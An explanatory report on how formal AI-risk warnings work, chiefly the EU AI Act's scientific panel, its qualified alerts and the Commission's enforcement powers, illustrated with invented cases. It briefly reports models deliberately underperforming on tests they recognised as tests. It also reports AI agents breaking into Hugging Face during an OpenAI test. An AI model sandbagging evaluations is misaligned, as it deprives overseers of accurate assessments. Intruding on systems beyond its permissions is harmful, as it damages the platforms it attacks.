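# Formal Warning Channels for AI Risk and Their Power to Compel Action

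## What counts as a formal AI warning, and when is it binding?

A formal warning channel for AI risk is a body or procedure that a government, a law or an international agreement sets up to tell decision-makers about dangers from advanced AI. As of December 2026, the main ones are the scientific panel under the European Union's AI Act, the national AI safety and security institutes, and the International AI Safety Report, a research survey that scientists write for governments. All are recent. The United Kingdom announced its institute in November 2023. The European Commission, the EU's executive, appointed the panel's 60 independent experts on 1 June 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026).

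A government can lawfully give a body the job of warning without requiring anyone to respond. In the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), ministers hoped that the Institute's tests of AI systems would act as an "early warning system", but specified that it is not a regulator and holds no responsibility for decisions to release a system. Its staff have done their whole job once they report an alarming finding. Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, a proposal that borrows from bank regulation, sees the same gap across the field, where researchers have built many tools for discovering risks but far fewer for getting discoveries to people who can act on them.

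A warning is binding when a legal rule requires its recipient to do something because they received it. The seriousness of the danger does not affect whether the warning is binding. A junior inspector's form may well bind a minister if a statute attaches a consequence to it, whereas a letter from every living Turing Award winner binds nobody.

### The models and the tests

Most of these channels concern what the AI Act calls general-purpose AI models. A model is the trained core of a product such as a chatbot. The European Commission's *Article 3* page defines a model as general-purpose if it can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and companies can build it into many other products. A program that only reads X-rays does not qualify. The definition also excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. That exclusion matters for warnings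 because a model can do damage while its developer is still testing it. Mehta notes that the Act places some duties on the makers of the most capable models during development, but that tools a laboratory builds purely for its own use remain largely outside any formal regime.

The Act defines systemic risk as a risk of large-scale harm that comes specifically from the most capable general-purpose models. The harm may affect public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole, and it must be able to spread through products that others have built on the model. The examples in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 110* include major accidents, disruption of critical sectors and damage to democratic processes. The Act compares each model with the most advanced ones on record, so the threshold for "most capable" changes over time. The law presumes that a model meets this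 threshold if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, or single steps of computer arithmetic. A machine performing a billion billion of these steps a second would need almost four months to complete that many.

Pre-release testing means examining a model before the public can use it. The British body, now called the AI Security Institute, describes several methods. In automated benchmarks, a model answers hundreds of questions, which gives a quick measure of its abilities. In red-teaming, experts on a particular threat try to get dangerous help from the model in realistic scenarios. In human uplift studies, which resemble medical trials, researchers give ordinary users, such as novices, access to AI and measure whether they get further with a potentially harmful task.

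Testers can confirm that a model is able to do something dangerous by getting it to do it, but if they fail, the model may still be able to, because they may not have asked in the right way. Mehta also cites experiments in which models deliberately underperformed on tests that they recognised as tests. The Institute therefore never endorses a model as safe.

### Four kinds of output

A test finding records what a model did under stated conditions. British findings go to the government, AI companies, national security partners and counterparts abroad, according to the UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet*. The public sees only some of them, because the results often contain sensitive material.

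An incident report comes from a developer and concerns something that has already gone wrong. In the EU, makers of models with systemic risk must report serious incidents, according to the European Commission's questions and answers on the AI Act. Article 3 defines a serious incident by its results: a death or serious harm to health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, an infringement of obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Read literally, this definition excludes near misses. Another weakness is that the developer writing the report has the most to lose from a frank account. Insiders and members of the public can now report suspected breaches of the Act through a whistleblower tool and a complaint tool, according to Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*.

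The main example of an alert about a named model is the qualified alert, a reasoned warning that the EU's scientific panel can send to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models. The panel needs reason to suspect a risk but doesn't need proof.

The remaining kind is the general scientific assessment, which covers the state of the field. One example is the International AI Safety Report, for which the British government ruled out policy recommendations when it commissioned the work. Another is the work of the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, though its first brief shows that the kinds can overlap. dpa-AFX's *UN Panel Calls For Stronger Safeguards As AI Agents Advance* reported in September 2026 that the panel had started from a single event, in which AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) broke into the online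 platform Hugging Face during an OpenAI test. The panel's experts then drew conclusions about how developers in general train such agents.

Mehta instead sorts reports by subject: dangerous capabilities, signs that a system is escaping control, security breaches such as model theft, and failures to align a model with its makers' intentions. This works better for sending a report to the right specialist, but the kind of document matters more for legal force, because laws attach consequences to incident reports or alerts and seldom to topics.

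### From no duty to a duty to act

In a hypothetical case, a state laboratory writes to a ministry of health to report that a popular chatbot will explain how to cut a hospital's backup power.

If the law only permits the laboratory to write to the ministry, the ministry has no legal duty to read the letter or act on it.

A *duty to decide* adds a deadline. The ministry now has fourteen days to decide whether to investigate. If an official decides against it on the thirteenth day and closes the file, the ministry has met its legal duty, and the laboratory may never learn why.

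Under a *duty to answer*, the official must also give reasons. She writes back that hospitals replaced the generators in question years ago. The laboratory can check this claim, and if it is false, her written reply shows that she made it.

A *duty to act* sets the measure in advance. Once the laboratory confirms its finding in a repeat test, the ministry must order the chatbot off the market until the developer repairs it. The official only has to verify that the repeat test took place. Each step up the scale moves some of the decision from the ministry to the laboratory, and at the top the laboratory in effect decides.

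Real provisions can be hard to place on this scale, and reading one text alone can mislead. As of December 2026, the EU's qualified alert carries a duty to decide. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025), the AI Office must evaluate the alert and decide within two weeks whether to launch any measures. If it launches none, it closes the alert. The Act's preamble, which imposes no duties itself, describes alerts that "trigger follow-ups, such as investigations" (the wording is in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 163*, a law firm's copy), which sounds close to a duty to act. The operative text, on the European Commission's *Article 90* page, provides only that the Commission "may" use its powers after an alert, which sounds like no duty at all. The implementing regulation also contains a duty to answer, since the AI Office must state its reasons when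 it refuses to help the panel obtain information from a developer.

The scale measures what the law requires, and a government may still act quickly when it has no legal duty to. On 25 November 2026, the European Commission reported that the AI Office had sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information about recent loss-of-control incidents. The requests included questions from the scientific panel, but the Commission did not mention a qualified alert.

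### The government and the developer

A rule may bind the government that receives a warning, the developer that the warning concerns, or both. When the EU panel sends an alert, the AI Office must make a decision, but the company doesn't have to do anything until the Commission takes a further step, such as demanding documents or designating the model as one with systemic risk. Designation requires the company to assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against cyberattack.

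Mandatory incident reporting laws require developers to send reports, but they don't require the office receiving them to act unless another clause says so. Without such a clause, the office could legally shelve every report, so a mandatory report is not necessarily a binding warning, though the two are easy to confuse.

A warning can also influence a company without any legal rule behind it. The British AI Security Institute says its close collaboration with AI companies allows it to support their safety decisions. A company that tightens a safeguard after talking with the institute has responded to a warning, but it had no legal duty to do so.

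### How a warning gets lost

Even a well-drafted duty can fail if the arrangements around it are poor. Imagine that a state laboratory tests a new model called Heron and finds that it can break into the software that runs water pumps. The laboratory emails its report to five ministries. The interior ministry thinks the report is a matter of water policy. The environment ministry, which makes water policy, assumes that the cyber agency is handling it, and the cyber agency is waiting for a request from one of the ministries. No one responds, although everyone has read the report. The country lacks *ownership*, the assignment of a named person or office that must respond to a warning.

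So the government makes the head of its water agency responsible for all such reports. A year later the laboratory tests Heron's successor, which gets into the pumps in two of twenty attempts in April and in seven of twenty in June. The testers disagree about whether seven is a lot. They decide to run more tests, and the model goes on sale before those are finished. The head of the water agency would have responded to a report, but she has not received one. This time the system lacks a *trigger*, a condition fixed in advance that requires a report, a warning or a measure when it occurs.

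The government then requires a report within a day whenever five of twenty attempts succeed. The next report reaches the right official on time. The head of the water agency orders the waterworks to disconnect their pumps from the internet, which is the most she has the power to do. Only the minister can halt sales of the model. Since there is no rule on when to involve the minister, she sends a polite note, which waits nine days behind others. The country lacked *escalation*, the passing of a warning to a higher authority or a stronger measure when set conditions are met.

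Mehta's proposal tries to supply all of this before an incident happens. Specialist working groups would own the response in their field, controls would tighten when test results crossed a threshold declared in advance, and the most serious cases would go to the US National Security Council. He offers it as a voluntary pilot that could later become law. He acknowledges that, at the time of writing in 2026, neither the Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers US export controls, nor the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which evaluates models, had a mandate to receive compulsory incident reports or to take enforcement action based on them. EU law names the AI Office as the recipient of the panel's alerts, but Article 3 provides that references to the AI Office mean the Commission, so responsibility falls to a large institution rather than a particular official.

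As of December 2026 the main channels run as follows.

| Who warns | Whom | About what |
|---|---|---|
| EU scientific panel | AI Office of the European Commission | A general-purpose model that the panel suspects of a concrete risk at EU level, or of meeting the conditions for systemic risk |
| Developers of models with systemic risk, under the AI Act | AI Office | Serious incidents |
| Insiders and members of the public, through the complaint and whistleblower tools | Authorities that enforce the AI Act | Suspected breaches of the Act |
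| UK AI Security Institute, part of the Cabinet Office | British and allied governments, AI companies | Capabilities and weaknesses that its tests reveal |
| CAISI in the United States | Federal government, AI companies | Mainly cyber, biological and chemical risks |
| International AI Safety Report | Governments and the public | Capabilities and risks of advanced AI in general |
| UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI | UN member states | Broad questions, beginning with human control of AI agents |

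## How does the EU scientific panel issue a qualified alert?

Article 68 of the AI Act creates the scientific panel, and Article 90 gives it the power to send qualified alerts to the AI Office. The steps are in Implementing Regulation 2025/454, a type of law in which the Commission fills in the details of an Act, adopted on 7 March 2025. Since the AI Office is part of the Commission, the Commission wrote the procedure for warning itself. But the regulation had to cover how the panel issues alerts and how it asks the AI Office for help, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 68*, which reproduces the provision. The Commission also had to put its draft to a committee of officials from the member states.

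### Sixty members chosen by the Commission

Article 68 has applied since 2 August 2025, but the panel did not exist until its members were appointed on 1 June 2026. The Commission took applications from 16 June to 14 September 2025, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu. The panel has 60 members, the maximum the implementing regulation allows, and they serve renewable two-year terms.

The regulation requires the panel to include at least one expert from each EU member state and each non-EU country in the European Economic Area, as long as a qualified person applies. No country may have more than three experts, and at least four-fifths of the panel must come from these countries. The European Commission's list has 60 members, of whom 49 come from the EU, Norway or Iceland, one more than the rule requires. All 27 member states are represented, and seven of them (Belgium, France, Germany,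 Italy, Poland, Spain and Sweden) have three experts each. The eleven experts from other countries include two Americans, two Britons, a Chinese national and two Canadians, one of whom is the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio.

Most panel members work at universities, and the rest come from independent research, civil society or organisations linked to the public sector. Their expertise ranges from frontier AI and technical auditing to effects on society, according to the European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). Walter Quattrociocchi of Sapienza University in Rome, for instance, studies how disinformation spreads online. In Key4biz's *I nuovi esperti UE per governare l’AI*, he argued that delegating tasks to AI systems requires working out how to define and measure reliability.

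The panel recommends a chair and a vice-chair by majority vote, and the Commission appoints them. The members nominated Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Ireland as chair and Nicolas Moës of Belgium as vice-chair. Both were acting in those posts by November, when they met the Act's other advisory bodies (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

The independence rules mainly concern ties to industry. Under the European Commission's implementing regulation, members may not work for an AI developer during their term, or hold a contract with one that could affect their independence. This rule does not in itself exclude former employees of AI companies, because it applies only during the term. Members must also declare any interest that might reasonably appear to compromise their independence, including through close relatives, and the Commission publishes the declarations. More broadly, Article 68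 forbids members to seek or take instructions from anyone, which must include the AI Office.

### Two grounds for an alert

Under Article 90 of the EU AI Act, the panel may send an alert if it has reason to suspect that a general-purpose model poses a "concrete identifiable risk at Union level" or meets the conditions in Article 51 for classification as a model with systemic risk.

The first ground for an alert is that a particular general-purpose model poses a definite, identifiable risk "at Union level". The model can be below the systemic-risk threshold. On 9 October 2026 the panel held a special meeting on loss-of-control incidents, how well people can monitor models, and recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build better AI. A finding that models in general are becoming harder to monitor would be serious, but it would not support an alert on this ground unless the experts also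 showed why a particular model creates an identifiable risk. Article 90 does not explain what "at Union level" adds, though a fault that threatens a single town would presumably not qualify.

The second ground, that a model meets the Article 51 conditions, requires no evidence of danger. A model can meet them in either of two ways, as artificialintelligenceact.eu summarises them. It may have high-impact capabilities, which the law presumes once its training passes the computing threshold. Or the Commission may decide that its capabilities or impact are equivalent, based on factors such as the size of the training data and the number of registered users. If a developer trained a model above the threshold without disclosing it, panel members who worked this out from the developer's electricity use could alert the AI Office without testing the model. If the model were below the threshold, they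 would in effect be arguing that the Commission should designate it anyway.

An alert must name a point of contact at the developer, describe the relevant facts, give the panel's reasons and include any other information the panel considers relevant. Members may use material they have gathered themselves. Neither the Act nor the regulation requires a successful test, an estimate of probability or a ranking of severity. These modest requirements fit the low standard of "reason to suspect", but they also allow the AI Office to reply that it needs more information.

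Article 90 requires an alert to include the contact details of the provider of the model "with systemic risk". This wording is odd because the first ground for an alert covers models outside that class, and the second covers models that the Commission may not yet have placed in it. The sensible reading is that the panel must give the contact details of whichever company made the model.

### An invented alert, step by step

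In this invented case, the company Osier sells a general-purpose model, Tamarind, in the summer of 2027. Osier trained it with too little computing power to reach the systemic-risk threshold. Three panel members discover that Tamarind can find exploitable flaws in the software that controls railway signals in nine EU countries, which gives them a good argument that the risk exists at Union level. The table shows how their alert proceeds under the European Commission's implementing regulation. A rapporteur is the panel member leading a task, and contributors assist.

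| Date in 2027 | What happens | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Monday 5 July | The three members start drafting an alert. | Members may do this at any time on their own initiative (Article 7). |
| Friday 9 July | The Commission consults the chair and appoints one of the three as rapporteur and the others as contributors. | The Commission may make these appointments but need not (Article 7). |
| Friday 16 July | The rapporteur asks the AI Office to obtain Osier's test records. Twenty-one members have authorised the request. | At least a third of the members, or 20 of 60, must authorise it (Article 15). |
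| Friday 30 July | The AI Office refuses and explains that the request is too broad. | It has two weeks to process a complete request and must give reasons for a refusal (Article 16). |
| Friday 3 September | The panel votes on an alert based on the members' own tests: 33 in favour, 8 against, 18 absent and 1 abstaining. | An alert needs a majority of all members, or 31 of 60 (Article 18). |
| Monday 6 September | The rapporteur sends the alert through the AI Office's secure interface. | The AI Office has two weeks from receipt of a complete alert, here until 20 September (Article 19). |
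| Thursday 16 September | The AI Office asks how often Tamarind's attacks succeed. | It may ask for more information at any time before it decides (Article 19). |
| Monday 27 September | The members send the results of further tests. | The alert now counts as complete (Article 19). |
| Monday 11 October | The AI Office closes the alert. | It must either launch a measure or close the alert (Article 19). |

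The vote in September would have failed with 30 members in favour and nobody against, because the regulation requires a majority of the members rather than of the votes cast. An absent member therefore has the same effect as one who objects. The Commission justified this requirement by the consequences an alert could have for the company concerned, and one mistaken expert should not be able to put a developer under official suspicion. The drawback is that the few members who understand railway software must persuade colleagues who specialise in fundamental rights or in measuring computing power.

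The panel's rules of procedure could make the majority easier to reach. The regulation requires these rules to cover voting, including by silence procedure, in which a text passes unless members object before a deadline. If the panel could adopt alerts this way, members who did not respond might count as supporters. It is unclear whether this would satisfy Article 18, which requires a decision by at least a majority of the members.

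If the regulation is read literally, the AI Office's question on 16 September extended the deadline from two weeks to five. The two weeks run from receipt of the complete alert, and an alert isn't complete until the missing information arrives, so a new two-week period began on 27 September and ended on 11 October. The clause could also be read as pausing the deadline. The AI Office had used ten of its fourteen days when it asked its question, so in that case it would have had until 1 October.

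Under either reading, the regulation does not limit how many questions the AI Office may ask or how long it may take to frame them, as long as it asks before the two weeks run out. In the invented case, the members could run more tests themselves. If the AI Office had instead asked for something that only Osier's records could show, it would have been asking the members for evidence that it had refused in July to help them obtain. The alert could then have stayed incomplete indefinitely without the AI Office missing a deadline. The regulation does not prevent this, though nothing suggests that anyone at the AI Office plans to do it.

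If the AI Office had decided to act on 11 October, it would first have had to inform the European Artificial Intelligence Board, on which the member states sit. The office could have begun with a request for information, the mildest of the Commission's powers. The secretariat, in consultation with the chair, would then have appointed a rapporteur and two contributors from the panel to advise the Commission on the measures. The panel therefore keeps a role only if the AI Office takes up the case. The regulation doesn't forbid a second alert about the same model, but members who wanted one would have to win another vote.

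### The panel's dependence on the AI Office

The AI Office cannot veto an alert. Panel members decide for themselves whether to draft one, and only they vote on it. The AI Office can still influence an alert because members need its support while preparing it.

The panel is supported by a secretariat, which the AI Office runs jointly with the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's in-house science service. Under the European Commission's implementing regulation, the secretariat identifies conflicts of interest among the experts and monitors whether they follow the panel's rules of procedure. It also proposes those rules, which the panel adopts by majority vote, but only in agreement with the secretariat. The panel therefore needs the consent of people who work for the body it is supposed to warn in order to set its own rules. The rules may add more specific steps for issuing alerts. An extra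 round of internal review, for example, could delay a warning by weeks.

A shared secretariat has advantages too. An advisory body of part-time experts can't easily run a secure computer system or arrange its own meetings, and staff who know how the AI Office works can tell someone drafting an alert what the office will want to see. The arrangement would be easier to defend if the secretariat didn't have to consent to the rules on alerts.

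Access to developers' data is the more serious problem. Only an appointed rapporteur can ask the AI Office to obtain a company's documents, and the regulation is inconsistent about who makes the appointment. Under Article 7 the Commission appoints the rapporteur, under Article 15 the secretariat does, and under the preamble the chair and the secretariat do so together. In all three versions, the Commission or its staff have a say. Members who start an alert on their own initiative have no right to a rapporteur, and without one they can't request documents.

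The rapporteur must then show that the task cannot be done without the documents and that the request goes no further than the task requires. Even if the AI Office agrees, it "may" prepare a request for the Commission to send to the developer, but the regulation does not require it to. Once the documents arrive, the AI Office can still withhold them from the panel if it foresees a risk to data security or confidentiality.

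These hurdles exist because a company's test records may contain trade secrets or instructions for an attack, and a leak would harm people besides the developer. But the restrictions are hard to reconcile with the voting rule, because only the rapporteur and two contributors may see the documents while an alert needs 31 votes. At least 28 members would therefore have to accept their colleagues' account of evidence they couldn't read themselves.

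Members can also find evidence by testing a model that is on public sale, as in the Tamarind case, or by using published research. If at least three members ask, the chair may request that the secretariat organise a hearing with outside parties. But the Commission must publish the conclusions and say who took part, so a hearing is a poor place to discuss an unrepaired flaw. Members need the developer's data most when they can't access the model themselves. Even EU officials waited months to test Anthropic's Mythos after the US government imposed export controls on it, according to The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*.

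The payment rules are similar. The Commission pays rapporteurs and contributors for tasks that the AI Office has requested, but the regulation offers no fee for an alert that members draft on their own initiative. The three people who investigated Tamarind would therefore have worked without pay for 14 weeks, though they could claim travel expenses. An expert with a university job may be able to afford this.

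The Commission also selects the panel's experts, renews their terms and fills vacancies from a reserve list. It can dismiss them only on narrow grounds, mainly breaches of the rules on independence and confidentiality, and issuing an unwelcome alert is not one of those grounds. But the regulation does not require the Commission to explain why it did not reappoint an expert. The current members' terms end in mid-2028.

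Some panel members also work for the Commission. The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants* reported in summer 2026 that the AI Office had appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford professor, as its Lead Scientific Adviser. The Commission still listed him as a panel member on 5 November. The independence rules restrict ties to AI developers but do not mention ties to the Commission, so the two roles appear to be compatible. Abate has only one of the panel's 60 votes, and an adviser who understands the panel's reasoning might help an alert get a fair hearing. But he may advise the AI Office on whether to take up an alert that he voted on.

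The Commission can also hire panel members to evaluate models on its behalf. Because this could create a conflict of interest, the regulation requires the Commission to check whether the work would affect the expert's independence in a current panel task. If it would, the expert gives up the panel task and continues with the evaluation.

The AI Office's resources and independence affect how much the panel can rely on it. The office has around 125 staff for all its duties, The New Indian Express reports. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act, has called on the Commission to guarantee the office political backing, operational independence and more technical staff. An understaffed office may well ask for more information when it actually lacks the time to read what it already has.

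### Reasons and publication

Under the implementing regulation, the AI Office has two weeks to process three kinds of submission: national authorities' requests for the panel's help in policing products, the panel's requests for a developer's data, and the panel's alerts. The Office must give reasons for refusing either kind of request, but the regulation does not mention reasons for closing an alert. It also doesn't explicitly require the Office to tell the panel that an alert has been closed, although members would probably see this because the secure interface must include a function for closing alerts.

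The omission is striking because the clause on incomplete alerts repeats the clause on incomplete data requests almost word for word. It even refers to a "requesting member" who must "substantiate the request", although an alert is not a request and comes from the whole panel. The drafters evidently copied the deadline but left out the duty to explain. They may have thought that written reasons would reveal how the Commission intends to investigate a company, or they may have overlooked the point.

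The panel's rules of procedure are unlikely to close this gap, because the regulation lets them add detail on how members issue alerts but not on how the AI Office handles them. It is also unclear whether the panel has adopted any rules. The regulation requires the Commission to publish them, but the Commission mentioned none on the panel's page, last updated on 5 November 2026, or in its report on the panel's 23 November meeting. According to Uuk, the Act's Advisory Forum, a separate body that represents industry and civil society among others, had adopted its own rules a week before that meeting.

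General EU law may do more to require the AI Office to explain why it closed an alert. Article 296 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union requires legal acts to state their reasons, and the right to good administration in Article 41 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights requires the administration to give reasons for its decisions. Panel members could argue that these rules apply because Article 19 of the regulation calls the AI Office's choice a decision. The Commission could answer that the rules protect people and companies whose legal position a decision changes. Closing an alert leaves the developer's duties the same, and the panel is an adviser with no rights of its own at stake. The Commission's argument seems stronger for a closed alert, but no alert has come before a court.

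It is also doubtful that the public would ever learn of an alert. The regulation's list of what the secretariat must publish without undue delay does not include alerts. The nearest item is the panel's "opinions or recommendations" on its tasks under Article 68. Alerting the AI Office is one of those tasks, so an alert could arguably count as an opinion. But other parts of the regulation treat alerts as a separate matter under Article 90, and even published opinions must leave out information to protect trade secrets and the EU's strategic interests. A journalist who suspected that a closed alert existed could request it under the EU's access-to-documents rules, but the Commission may withhold documents to protect commercial interests or investigations.

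The member states may not hear of a closed alert either. The AI Office must inform the Board before it launches a measure, and must report regularly on the panel's requests for data and its decisions about them, but the regulation does not require it to report the alerts it closes. Panel members could not easily raise the matter, because they have signed declarations of confidentiality and the Commission can dismiss them for a breach. In the Tamarind case, the railway authorities in nine countries might never learn that a majority of the panel had voted to send a warning.

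As of December 2026, a qualified alert creates a duty to decide. It would also create a duty to answer only if a court held that the general rules on giving reasons apply. The AI Office's power to ask for more information weakens the duty to decide, as does the lack of any consequence in the regulation for missing the deadline. An alert that nobody has processed after two weeks stays with the AI Office and is neither passed to a higher official nor treated as accepted.

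## What can the European Commission compel, and what has it done so far?

The European Commission's main powers over developers of general-purpose models are to demand information, evaluate a model, request that the developer change or withdraw it, designate it as a model with systemic risk, and impose fines. The scientific panel has none of these powers. According to the Future of Life Institute, the non-profit that runs artificialintelligenceact.eu, developers' duties began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could enforce them only from 2 August 2026. Developers of models released before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

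In the invented Tamarind case, the AI Office closed the panel's alert about a model, made by the company Osier, that could find flaws in railway signalling software. Suppose it had decided to act instead.

### Requests for information

The AI Office would probably start by asking Osier for information. According to the European Commission's *Article 91* page, the Commission can request the documentation that the Act requires a developer to keep, or anything else it needs to assess whether the developer is complying. It doesn't have to suspect a breach first. Osier would have to answer, and although its lawyers could reply on its behalf, the company would remain responsible if they sent something incomplete or false.

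A request must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information sought, set a deadline and mention the possible fines. These requirements make it easier for the developer to challenge an excessive request. Article 91 sets no minimum time for a reply, so the Commission could demand an answer within days.

Much of what the AI Office learns comes from conversations that involve no formal power. In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the European Commission calls these technical compliance dialogues a "first tool of choice" and reserves its formal powers for when dialogue is not enough. Companies may speak more freely in these dialogues. But a developer that gives a misleading answer in one doesn't risk the specific fine for misleading answers under Article 91, although it could still breach its general duty to cooperate with the Commission.

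### Evaluations

If Osier's answers left questions open, the AI Office might want to test Tamarind itself. The European Commission's *Article 92* page gives two grounds for an evaluation. If the information gathered under Article 91 is insufficient, the AI Office may check whether a developer is meeting its obligations. It may also investigate systemic risks at Union level, "in particular" after an alert that a model poses a concrete risk. The words "in particular" mean that an alert is not required. In either case, the AI Office must consult the Board.

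The AI Office can investigate systemic risks only in models already classified as posing them, and Osier trained Tamarind with too little computing power for it to be classified automatically. A compliance check would not help much either, because the developer of an ordinary model mainly has to keep technical documentation, inform the companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The AI Office could hardly justify simulating an attack on railway signals to check those duties. An alert about a small model like Tamarind can therefore lead to a safety evaluation only if the AI Office first designates the model as posing systemic risk.

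Once the AI Office has grounds for an evaluation, it can demand as much access as the developer's own employees have, under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026). This may include the source code, the servers and the model's weights, the numbers set in training that determine how the model behaves. The Commission can also require the developer to switch off logging that would record what the evaluators do. Otherwise, the developer could see the test questions and train the model to pass. The regulation entered into force on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, eight days after the enforcement powers began.

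The access must be appropriate to the purpose of the evaluation, and the Commission must specify in advance what it wants and by when. If it hires outside experts, it must consider whether they share owners, staff or funding with a developer and whether they have had contracts with one over at least the past 12 months. The developer can object to an expert in writing. The Commission may appoint members of the scientific panel without a call for applications, so someone who voted for the Tamarind alert could test Tamarind. Osier might complain that this person had already made up their mind, but the independence rules do not cover earlier opinions about a model.

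### Changes, restriction and recall

The Commission can request three kinds of measure "where necessary and appropriate", according to its *Article 93* page. It can ask a developer to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which contain the basic duties such as documentation. It can ask for mitigation measures if an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern" of a systemic risk at Union level. It can also ask the developer to restrict sales of the model, withdraw it or recall it. The Act calls these measures requests, but they are in effect orders because a developer that ignores one can be fined.

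The Commission needs an evaluation before it can request better safeguards, but Article 93 sets no such condition for requesting a model's withdrawal from the market. On a literal reading of the article, the Commission could ask Osier to withdraw Tamarind without testing it, but without an evaluation could not ask for a filter that blocks attacks on railways. The EU's courts would probably demand strong evidence for a withdrawal anyway, since EU law requires measures to be proportionate. Article 93 also does not let the Commission request that a developer meet its duties under Article 55, which contains the safety duties for models with systemic risk. If a developer neglects those duties, the Commission can still evaluate the model and request mitigation, or impose a fine.

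A developer of a model with systemic risk can avoid a contested order by offering commitments during talks with the AI Office. The Commission may make the commitments binding and declare that it has no further grounds for action. If the developer breaks them, the Commission can reopen the case.

The 2026 regulation also provides a faster route. Before opening proceedings, the Commission can order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, if there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or certain other public interests. It needs only a preliminary (*prima facie*) finding, but that finding must be of an infringement, so the power would not cover a dangerous model whose developer had followed every rule. Articles 91 to 93 and 101 of the Act do not mention interim measures, so a developer might argue that the Commission gave itself a power the legislature had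 not granted.

Article 94 gives model developers the procedural rights that EU product-safety law gives to other manufacturers. The Commission must normally state the exact grounds for a measure and give the company at least ten working days to respond, unless the matter is too urgent.

### Designation as a model with systemic risk

Developers must start this process themselves if their model has high-impact capabilities, by notifying the Commission within two weeks of the model meeting that condition or of learning that it will, according to the European Commission's *Article 52* page. A developer can argue in its notification that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk, but it must provide evidence, and the model keeps its status if the Commission is not persuaded.

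Since Tamarind doesn't meet the condition, the Commission would have to designate it using the criteria in an annex to the Act. It can do this on its own initiative or after the panel sends an alert about a concrete risk. Article 52 doesn't mention alerts in which the panel argues that a model meets the conditions for systemic risk, which is strange because designation is the obvious response to them. The omission has little practical effect, since the Commission can designate a model without any alert.

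Osier could ask for a reassessment six months after the decision, but only with new, detailed and objective reasons that had arisen since then. If the Commission refused, Osier would have to wait another six months before asking again. Meanwhile, Osier would have to assess and reduce the risk to the railways, and the AI Office could evaluate Tamarind as a model with systemic risk.

### Fines

The Commission can fine the developer of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to the European Commission's *Article 101* page. The maximum is €600 million for a company with a turnover of €20 billion. Below a turnover of €500 million, the €15 million limit applies, so a start-up earning €50 million could in theory be fined 30% of its revenue. A higher limit of €35 million or 7% of turnover applies to practices the Act prohibits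 altogether, such as certain kinds of social scoring, though some press reports, including The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*, give it as the ceiling.

There are four grounds for a fine, and each requires intent or negligence:

- the developer infringed the relevant provisions of the Act;
- it ignored a request for information or answered it incorrectly, incompletely or misleadingly;
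- it failed to comply with a measure requested under Article 93;
- it refused access for an evaluation.

Harm alone is not a listed ground for a fine. If Tamarind stopped trains in nine countries even though Osier had assessed the risk properly and taken every reasonable precaution, the Commission could order changes but would struggle to justify a fine.

Developers have the strongest safeguards when the Commission seeks to fine them. The Commission must send the developer its preliminary findings and, under the 2026 regulation, allow at least 21 days for a written reply. The developer then receives the documents cited in the findings, with business secrets removed. Named outside lawyers and experts may read almost the whole file without redactions, but they can't pass it on to the company. The panel's internal documents and correspondence stay confidential, so Osier might never read the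 alert that started its case unless the Commission cited it. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase a fine.

Edwin Weijdema, a technology executive at the software company Veeam, said in Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) that he expected corrective orders to outnumber heavy fines in the first year. He thought an order to stop using a system until its owner could prove compliance might hurt more than a single fine.

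### What an alert adds

The Commission can use all five powers without an alert. As of December 2026, these were the main ways other people could bring a problem to its attention:

| Route | Who can use it | What they get in return |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified alert | A majority of the scientific panel | A decision within two weeks of a complete alert |
| Request for help with an investigation | National authorities examining a high-risk AI system built on a general-purpose model | Information about the underlying model |
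| Downstream complaint | Companies that build AI systems on another company's model | A chance to comment before the Commission closes proceedings that their complaint started |
| Whistleblower tool | People with professional links to a developer | Anonymity and a secure inbox for following the report |
| General complaints tool | Any person or organisation, though not about the duties of model developers | A reference number and a confidential review |

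An alert mainly adds the two-week deadline, which the Future of Life Institute considers particularly useful for enforcement. An alert may also help the Commission in court, because a reasoned suspicion shared by at least 31 independent experts would support the claim that a demand for source code was necessary. In other respects, the panel is worse off than a company that files a complaint. If the Commission opened proceedings after the Tamarind alert and later dropped them, the 2026 regulation would not require it to hear the panel first, although it must hear a downstream company whose complaint began a case.

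Members of the public have the least influence over models. The Institute thinks Article 85 of the Act could be read to let anyone complain about a model developer to a national authority, which could then ask the Commission to act. The Commission's complaints tool excludes such cases, so someone would have to test this reading.

### Models that cause harm during testing

According to *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026), OpenAI's technical report attributed the broadest confirmed role in the July 2026 Hugging Face break-in to a research model that the company used only internally. The Commission's power to act on such an incident depends on whether the Act covers a model that nobody outside the company can buy.

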